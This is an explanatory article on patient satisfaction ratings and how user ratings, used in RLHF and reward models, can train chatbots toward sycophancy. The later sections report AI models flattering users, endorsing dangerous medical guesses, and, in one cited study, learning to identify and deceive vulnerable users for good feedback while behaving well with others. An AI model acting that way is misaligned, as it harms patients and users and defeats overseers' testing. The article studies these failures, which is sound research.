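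Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. The physicians who supervised the chats never had to stop one for safety reasons. Satisfaction and clinical quality were both good, but three features of the study limit what we can conclude about how the two are related.

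There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how satisfied the same patients would have been with a questionnaire or another chatbot. The supervising physician also spoke to each patient straight after the chat, to address concerns and correct any mistakes. Patients filled in the survey after that, so some of their satisfaction may have been with the doctor. The physician's check is a sensible way to protect patients, but it removes the situation in which a satisfied patient leaves with a false belief.

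Patients also never saw the management plans that AMIE wrote for each case, which the researchers kept for their own analysis. Clinicians who did not know whether a plan came from AMIE or a human clinician judged AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the human clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Patients had not seen the plans, so their satisfaction ratings could not have reflected this difference. Even if they had read them, few would have known which tests were unnecessary or what they cost.

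Richter and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found no randomised trials of how language models affect communication between doctors and patients. The results they found on satisfaction were mixed and too few to combine. The visit-preparation study has since added a randomised comparison of satisfaction, but it provides little evidence on what happened afterwards, because only 59 people reported in a follow-up survey that they had seen a clinician within two weeks. The visit matched expectations for 78.3% of those who used the preparation tool and 69.2% of those who used the plain chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

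### People who do not answer

A satisfaction score describes the people who gave one, and they may differ from everyone else. An invented example shows how much this can matter. After 1,000 conversations, 600 people are satisfied and 400 are not. The survey gets replies from 70% of the satisfied people and 30% of the rest:

| | Conversations | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 420 |
| Not satisfied | 400 | 120 |
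| Share satisfied | 60% | 78% |

The developer reports 78% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. If an update then annoys the dissatisfied users so much that only 15% of them stay to answer, they send 60 replies instead of 120, and the score rises to 88% although nobody is happier.

About 53% of the conversations in the visit-preparation study produced a survey response, close to the 54% in this example. The preparation tool's true satisfaction rate could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if all the non-respondents were dissatisfied, to 86%, if they were all satisfied. Both extremes are implausible, but they show how much the accuracy of the published 74.0% depends on the views of people who did not respond.

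The difference between the preparation tool's score and the plain chatbot's is more reliable than either score alone. Response rates were similar (53% and 56%, respectively), as were the proportions of people who gave up before the end. If non-response inflated both scores by about the same amount, the difference between them would be roughly right. Researchers can check whether it did by recording where people stop and contacting a random sample of those who did not reply.

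Brodeur and colleagues had a much higher response rate, with about 91% of patients answering the survey after the chat. The missing answers could change the share of satisfied patients by no more than about nine percentage points. But a high response rate cannot correct for who joined the study. Patients needed a computer because the researchers did not allow phones. Most participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made most of the clinic's urgent care visits.

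### Scores close to the maximum

Even when everyone replies, high scores make improvements hard to detect, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. If 70% of users already give a chatbot 5 out of 5, at most 30% can give an improved version a higher score, however good it is. Huang and colleagues found a median of 4 out of 5 for every quality they measured, and averages between 3.77 and 4.26. Surveys about doctors have the same problem.

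A scale with more points may help a little, and so may asking people to choose between two answers. Huang and colleagues used a related technique when they asked caregivers what mattered to them. Caregivers could put no more than three qualities at the same level of importance, so they had to make distinctions they might otherwise have avoided.

### Thumbs-up buttons

Many chatbots ask for even less than a score out of five and simply put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The buttons are cheap and can collect opinions from people who would never fill in a survey. But when few people press them, the result depends heavily on who bothers. Take 10,000 invented conversations, of which 8,000 pleased the user:

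| Who presses a button | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pleased users, 5% of displeased users | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 5% of pleased users, 1% of displeased users | 400 | 20 | 95% |

The true figure is 80% in both rows. Redesigning the button, or a change in who uses the chatbot, could therefore shift the approval rate even if the answers stayed the same.

A thumbs-up also doesn't show why the user liked the answer. One user may press it for a correct diagnosis, another for a kind sentence and another for permission to stay at home. This matters more once developers use the votes to train the next model. People usually vote, if at all, just after reading the answer, before they can find out whether it was right. The man with chest pressure could have pressed the button while he was still relieved, and his vote would remain in the data even if he had a heart attack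 four days later.

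## What happened when doctors were judged by patient satisfaction

Patients rated doctors and hospitals long before they rated chatbots, and in the US the scores can affect pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reports that health plans use satisfaction surveys to evaluate physicians and calculate their bonuses. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had an incentive scheme for hospitals in which answers to HCAHPS, the hospital version of CAHPS, made up 30% of the performance score in the 2014 financial year, according to slides from UCLA.

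Critics worry that doctors will earn good ratings by giving patients what they ask for, whether or not it helps. Fenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Defenders of the ratings reply that patients notice careless treatment, so doctors with good scores usually provide good care.

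### Spending and deaths

Fenton and colleagues studied 51,946 adults from a US survey that interviews people repeatedly over two years. All of them had seen a doctor in the first year. They reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these five answers, divided people into four groups by satisfaction, and looked at the care each group received the following year. For 36,428 people, they also checked death records over an average of 3.9 years.

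The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care.

| Outcome | Difference in the most satisfied group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
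| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Overall, 3.8% of the people followed up died. If the risk in the least satisfied group had been 3.5%, a 26% increase would mean about 4.4% in the most satisfied group.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no benefit but some risk. That could explain part of the extra spending, but it is a weak explanation for the deaths. In a commentary quoted in the MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich notes that the difference in deaths was far larger than the difference in more immediate outcomes such as hospital admissions. For 9% more spending to cause 26% more deaths, the extra care would have to be remarkably dangerous. Risk also did not rise steadily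 with satisfaction. The two middle groups had almost the same risk of death as the least satisfied group (8% and 2% higher, neither difference statistically significant).

A more likely explanation is confounding by illness, in which being ill affects both satisfaction and the risk of death. Someone with heart failure may see the same doctor every month, get longer appointments and come to depend on that doctor. That person may be very satisfied and is also more likely to die. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, also suggest that flaws in the method could have produced the result.

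Fenton and colleagues had anticipated this objection. The most satisfied people reported better health on average, and the difference in deaths grew to 44% when the researchers left out people in poor health and those with three or more of eight chronic diseases. Both findings count against the objection, but the eight diseases included arthritis and asthma and left out cancer. After adjusting for other measures of health, the researchers also found that people who called their health "poor" were more likely to be in the most satisfied group than people who called it "excellent", which is what confounding by illness would produce.

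Receiving more care may also make people more satisfied, rather than the reverse. Fenton and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by measuring satisfaction before the spending they were trying to predict and adjusting for spending in the first year. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used 2010–2011 data on 10,157 people from the same survey to predict satisfaction from spending. People with higher spending were more satisfied, but so were people in better health. The link between satisfaction and spending therefore has some independent support, but it could run in either direction.

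### Hospitals with better scores

Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience was generally associated with safer and more effective care. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* treats this link as established across a range of diseases, settings and study designs.

The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues, who found that higher patient satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning was associated with a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes work by Tsai and colleagues on major operations such as heart bypass surgery and hip replacement. They found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with high satisfaction scores than at those with low scores, mostly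 because patients needed less care after discharge and fewer were readmitted.

Satisfaction and recovery could plausibly go together because a patient who understands which pills to take at home is less likely to return to hospital, and may also rate the hospital higher for explaining it. But these comparisons have the same weaknesses as the study of deaths. A hospital with enough nurses may have both happier patients and fewer complications, even if neither causes the other. A complication can also lower a patient's rating, so reverse causation is again possible, this time favouring the defenders' case.

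The hospital results don't contradict those of Fenton and colleagues. As with the visit-preparation tool, higher average satisfaction can accompany better care even if individual ratings are a poor guide to its quality. Fenton and colleagues also cite a study of vulnerable older people in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of care.

### Antibiotics for coughs and colds

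Antibiotic prescribing is a clearer test because the right treatment is usually known. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Antibiotics can still cause side effects, and overusing them helps bacteria become resistant.

Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, studied 8,437 telemedicine visits to 85 doctors. About 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic prescription. The doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%, and those who prescribed more often tended to get higher satisfaction ratings (a correlation of 0.41), according to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). No doctor in the lower half for prescribing was in the top quarter for satisfaction.

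Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) studied a different service in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*. Its clinicians had been trained in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. The study included only visits for bronchitis, colds and cold-like infections, for which the researchers say antibiotics are never needed. Clinicians prescribed them in only 14.8% of the 47,695 rated visits. The table shows how many patients in each study gave the highest rating. The figures for Martinez and colleagues are as reported by Healthcare Dive.

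| Patient received | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |
| Another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| An antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

In both studies, patients who got another drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, were also more satisfied than those who got no prescription, and the difference was more than half as large as it was for antibiotics. Patients may partly have been rewarding the doctor for doing something.

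Kambam and colleagues question whether differences this small matter when almost everyone gives five stars. The differences probably matter little to patients, but they could matter to a clinician whose employer ranks staff by ratings. Patients rarely gave one star, but they did so in 2.4% of visits without a prescription, compared with 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic.

The smaller gap in the trained service suggests that communication helps, but the service had no untrained group for comparison. Its patients also used telemedicine in 2021 and 2022, when more kinds of people did, and may have had different expectations.

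Neither study assigned treatments at random, so something other than the prescription could explain the link. In a Sri Lankan hospital survey, *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center*, patients who got antibiotics were more likely to be satisfied than patients who got other drugs (odds ratio 2.3). But only 22% of those given an antibiotic knew it, so most cannot have been pleased about getting one. Perhaps they were sicker or had a more thorough examination.

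### Two studies of general practices

*Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England* (Ashworth, White and colleagues, 2015) combined 982,999 survey responses with prescribing data from 7,800 general practices. Practices that prescribed more antibiotics had higher satisfaction scores, and antibiotic volume predicted overall satisfaction better than any of 12 other measures of prescribing. The effect was small. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics would be expected to score 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower, though that would move it down three to six places out of 100 in the national ranking.

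That study compared different practices at about the same time, so it could not show what happens when a practice cuts back on antibiotics. Guthrie, Malcolm and colleagues (2022), in *Associations Between Declining Antibiotic Use in Primary Care in Scotland and Hospitalisation*, followed 876 practices from 2012 to 2018. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 15% overall and by about 30% in the quarter of practices that cut most. Median satisfaction also fell, from 91.4% to 85.7%, but no further in practices that had made bigger cuts. Hospital admissions for infection did not rise faster in those practices either.

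This is better evidence about the effect of cutting back, because the researchers accounted for how satisfied each practice's patients were at the start. It doesn't completely rule out the English estimate, though. The confidence interval includes the possibility that satisfaction fell by up to about 0.7 points more in the practices that cut most than in those that did not cut (0.22 points per unit of change in prescribing, multiplied by a difference of about 3.2 units). The English figures would predict a difference of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points, but the comparison is approximate because the two surveys measured satisfaction differently.

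The Scottish survey also went to a random sample of all patients, most of whom had probably not wanted an antibiotic. If 1 in 20 respondents had wanted one and their satisfaction fell by 10 points, the practice's score would fall by only half a point. A practice can therefore prescribe far fewer antibiotics with little effect on its score, even if some patients leave disappointed.

### Explaining instead of prescribing

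Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they deal with the concern behind it. Experiments on antibiotics give this only partial support. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers studies of delayed prescriptions, which patients are meant to use only if they don't get better, and of information booklets:

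| Approach | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Delayed prescription, two UK studies | Lower than in the comparison group, significantly so in one |
| Delayed prescription, New Zealand | Higher, but not significantly |
| Delayed prescription, Spain | No significant difference from an immediate prescription |
| Booklet, UK | Lower, but not significantly |

An earlier trial described in NEJM compared immediate, delayed and no antibiotics, and also included patient education. Patients who got an antibiotic immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, although their clinical outcomes were no better. Explanation can therefore limit the loss of satisfaction, but these studies don't show that it reliably prevents that loss.

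*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied with their consultation. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one. Clinicians' guesses about who was satisfied agreed with patients' own answers barely more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to keep a patient happy may therefore be prescribing to someone who would have been satisfied without it.

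A good explanation takes time, which a busy service may not allow. In the study by Kambam and colleagues, each extra minute raised the odds of five stars by 3%, while an antibiotic multiplied them by 2.56. A clinician would therefore need about 32 extra minutes to make up for not prescribing one (ln 2.56 ÷ ln 1.03), when the average visit lasted nine minutes. This calculation extends the trend far beyond a normal visit and treats all minutes as equally useful, so it probably understates the effect of a minute used well. In children's telemedicine visits, paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and were still more likely to get five stars (odds ratio 1.50), according to CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019). Their experience with worried parents may have helped, but parents may also trust a specialist more.

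### The hospital pain questions

HCAHPS used to include a question about how often hospital staff did everything they could to help with patients' pain. As US opioid deaths rose, critics argued that the question encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids. From the 2018 financial year, Medicare stopped counting the pain questions towards hospital payments. It then replaced them with questions about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and dropped those in 2019.

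There was little evidence that the original questions had increased prescribing. Medicare officials said they knew of no studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing. Lee and colleagues (2017) found that Michigan hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not get better pain scores. Prescribing more therefore did not seem to improve scores, but some doctors may have done it anyway because they believed it would.

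The replacement questions asked about experience rather than satisfaction, so a hospital could score well on them by discussing pain, even if the patient went home without opioids. But a halo effect can still influence the answers, because patients who get the prescription they hoped for may also remember the doctor as a better listener. Four of the five questions that Fenton and colleagues used asked how often doctors did particular things, and the most satisfied patients still had higher spending. *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*, a conference summary of the English study, reports that practices that prescribed more antibiotics scored higher on all six questions about the doctor and on both questions about overall satisfaction.

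## How user ratings become training signals

Ratings can affect a chatbot more directly than they affect a doctor, because developers can train the chatbot to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, regardless of why people liked them. A doctor who gets a low rating for refusing an antibiotic can still decide that refusing was right.

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example questions paired with good answers. Developers mostly use ratings in the next stage, preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

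### From a choice to a score

A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. Suppose the man with chest pressure asked the question. Answer A tells him bluntly that he may have angina and needs urgent assessment. Answer B tells him kindly that he has probably pulled a muscle and should rest. The developer stores the question, both answers and the rater's choice, along with thousands of other comparisons.

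The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the model predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A is ahead by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction. A high score therefore means that raters would probably choose that answer over the alternatives, and they may do so even if the answer is wrong.

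In the last step, the chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited set of human choices can shape a huge number of them. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

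Developers can use satisfaction ratings in training too. If one answer to a question got five stars and another got three, a developer can record the first as the preferred answer. A developer can also train a model to predict thumbs-up votes and use its predictions as the reward.

### When most raters miss the error

Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Raters who spot that answer B is unsafe choose A 95% of the time. The others see a blunt answer and a kind one, and choose B 70% of the time. If 20% of raters spot the error, the share who choose A is:

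0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.43

The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the difference between the scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.43 ÷ 0.57) ≈ −0.28

The reward model scores the dangerous answer, B, about 0.28 higher than the correct one. This gap accurately reflects the raters' preferences, since most of them preferred B. Collecting more comparisons from similar raters would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better measure of good medical advice.

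If *s* is the share of raters who spot the error, A gets a majority when 0.95*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*) > 0.5, which requires *s* to be above about 31%.

| Raters who spot the error | Choose A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | −0.55 |
| 20% | 43% | −0.28 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 2.04 |

Expert raters help because more of them spot the error. If clinicians do all the rating and spot it 90% of the time, A wins easily. If they share the rating with people who spot it 20% of the time, A still gets a majority once clinicians make more than about 15% of the comparisons, although its lead is tiny at that point.

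This assumes that experts who see a problem vote accordingly, but they may not. For example, all three health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer about the head injury, even though they rated the doctor's answer higher for quality.

Checking whether raters agree with each other does not solve the problem either, because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. In the example, raters who spot the error disagree with the majority 95% of the time, compared with 30% for everyone else. A developer who dropped the raters who disagreed most often would mainly lose the ones who knew the answer was dangerous.

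### How training enlarges a small preference

A split of 57% to 43% is not very lopsided, but training on it can produce a chatbot that nearly always gives the worse answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why. In the standard version of RLHF, training pushes the chatbot towards high scores but penalises it for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution to this trade-off is:

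new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original chatbot gives the man answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and B's score is 0.28 higher:

| β | Chance of the dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 30% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 64% |
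| 10 | 88% |

Real training only approximates this formula, and a real chatbot can write far more than two answers. But the table shows how a chatbot that was usually right can become usually wrong, even though its raters were fairly evenly divided.

A simpler method, best-of-N, needs no further training of the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the example, the man gets answer B whenever it appears at least once among the N. With four attempts, the chance of that is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), and it would be the same if B had the highest score by only 0.01.

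The original model's knowledge offers some protection. If it gave answer B 1% of the time, training with β at 5 would raise that to only 4%. The risk is greater when the model is uncertain, which may well happen when a patient leaves out important symptoms.

Shapira and his co-authors also work out which rater preferences cause the problem. When optimisation is weak, training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a false belief if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether they do depends on the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged across all pairings of an agreeing answer with a correcting one.

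The average log odds can favour a different kind of answer from the one that wins most pairings. Suppose agreement wins nine pairings by 55% to 45%, and correction wins a tenth by 95% to 5%. The average log odds for agreement are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10, or about −0.11, so the scores favour correction. One error that almost everyone recognises can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Strong training can still shift the chatbot towards agreement, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores may make up most of its output.

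The researchers tested the theory with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. Choosing from more answers then made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

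The reward models therefore gave corrections higher scores most of the time. The same training can make a chatbot more honest on one subject and more sycophantic on another. The questions came from general knowledge tests, so the proportions may differ for medicine.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are likely to hold the mistaken belief themselves. They have not tested this, but patient satisfaction ratings are collected this way. The man with chest pressure, for example, was more likely than a stranger to prefer the answer that confirmed his guess.

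### What raters have rewarded

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a public dataset from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair using 23 features and built a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of pairs not used to build it, about as good as a much larger preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs.

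Agreeing with a user is not always a fault, though, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account when they examined the Anthropic data and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from website users who compare two chatbots' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and the researchers compared the grades of the preferred and rejected answers.

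| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Winner agreed less | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, the largest group in every dataset, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. These results weaken the idea that people simply like flattery, but a model trained on these preferences could still learn that agreement is rewarded, and so agree even when a user is wrong.

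The datasets differed most where agreement was inappropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred correction. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while in the Anthropic data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

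Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, so its high figure fits the suspicion about people who share the mistake they are asking about. This support is weak because the three datasets also differed in their questions, answers and instructions. But the contrast is good evidence that the choice of raters, and what they are asked to do, affects how much a model learns to agree with users.

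Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring criteria for 20 desirable values, including empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for that. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on each set of criteria, and other copies to score well on criteria for the opposite value.

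The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, while 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding supportiveness can teach a model to agree, but not how often that happens in practice. A developer who wants a kinder medical chatbot might well choose supportiveness and empathy as goals.

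### Why affirming answers get good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that people reward an AI for taking their side. They first tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

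In three experiments, 2,405 people either imagined being in a conflict or discussed a real one from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that took their side or one that did not. Each range in the table covers the experiments for which the researchers reported that result.

| Participants' response | Change when the AI took their side |
|---|---|
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9–15% higher |
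| Trust in the AI's ability | 6–8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 6–9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to put things right, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the harmful answers.

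One experiment also varied the tone, giving some participants a warm, human-like answer and others a neutral, machine-like one with the same message. Lee told reporters that neutral delivery "made no difference", according to AP. Tone did not affect whether people thought they were right or whether they wanted to make amends. It did affect trust in the AI's integrity, which rose slightly less when an answer that took the participant's side was warm. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound more clinical would therefore probably not prevent the harm.

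These experiments concerned personal conflicts, not medicine. They compared answers that affirmed what the participant had done with answers that disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral answers because participants tended to read them as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism. A doctor who suspects angina has to contradict the patient's guess that the pain is muscular, but doesn't have to criticise the patient. Patients may also welcome a correction that could save their life more than one that tells them to apologise.

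### Training on feedback from users

Paid raters can follow instructions about what to look for, but users who press a thumbs-up button have none. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) explored what might happen if developers trained directly on such feedback. It simulated users in several everyday settings, including a therapy-style conversation, and rewarded the model when these users responded well.

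The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable ones. Since the study used simulated users, it shows that such behaviour can emerge but not how likely it is in a real product.

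In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

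The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

A hypothetical example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point higher than a sycophantic one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on thumbs-up data. If the thumbs-up data make up 20% of the total reward, the correct answer stays ahead by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40%, the sycophantic answer leads by 0.2 points, even though neither signal has changed.

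OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Such trials are partly based on thumbs-up votes, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a chatbot that has learned to win votes will tend to do well in them.

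OpenAI had the data to investigate what happened, but its explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the votes, so it is unclear from this case how much of the change the votes caused.

A thumbs-up for one of ChatGPT's health answers is a kind of patient satisfaction rating, but OpenAI does not say how many of the votes concerned health. In this episode, OpenAI used satisfaction ratings to train a chatbot that patients use, but it was not a dedicated medical chatbot trained on patients' ratings. None of the experiments described here involved one either, so the effect of such training on medical advice is still an inference from other subjects.

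### How much preference training is to blame

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this prediction on three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. One of their three tests used 500 medical and 500 mathematical questions. After the model answered, a simulated user objected, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

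| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

All three models often gave in before preference training, which made two of them less likely to do so. The other tests measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation of their feelings and choices. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

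This is strong evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer rewarded patient satisfaction, because these models learned from other preferences. Many of their fine-tuning examples also came from larger models already trained on preferences, so the small models may have indirectly learned people's preference for agreement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence. Experiments on training models to sound warmer suggest that fine-tuning alone can also cause problems.

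Another challenge comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which argues that models that give in to a user may be giving too much weight to whatever information is in front of them, rather than seeking the user's approval. The researchers told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim swayed the models by about the same amount in both cases. The models were more likely to accept a false claim if it seemed to come from a reliable source, such as an expert.

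These findings don't rule out a role for ratings. A model that learned to agree during training could keep doing so even with no user to please, just as it keeps the writing style that raters preferred. But the findings do suggest that teaching a model to resist its users could also make it reject correct suggestions. In tests that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. A medical chatbot that adopted suggestions as rarely as Opus 5 did in these tests might reject a patient's wrong guess about a pulled muscle, but it might also ignore a patient who correctly reports what a cardiologist told them.

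## What training for warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer who wants happier users can change a chatbot's tone without changing its advice. They trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models then made more mistakes, including on medical questions. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and drew wide press coverage, some of which misreported the size of the effect. Researchers disputed the cause in a later study.

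### Making the models warmer

The researchers selected 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 donated by ChatGPT users, balancing them across types of request such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. They used GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies in these conversations. They instructed it to keep every fact but write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal style. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

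Next they used supervised fine-tuning to teach five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) to write like this. The training used no ratings or reward model. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

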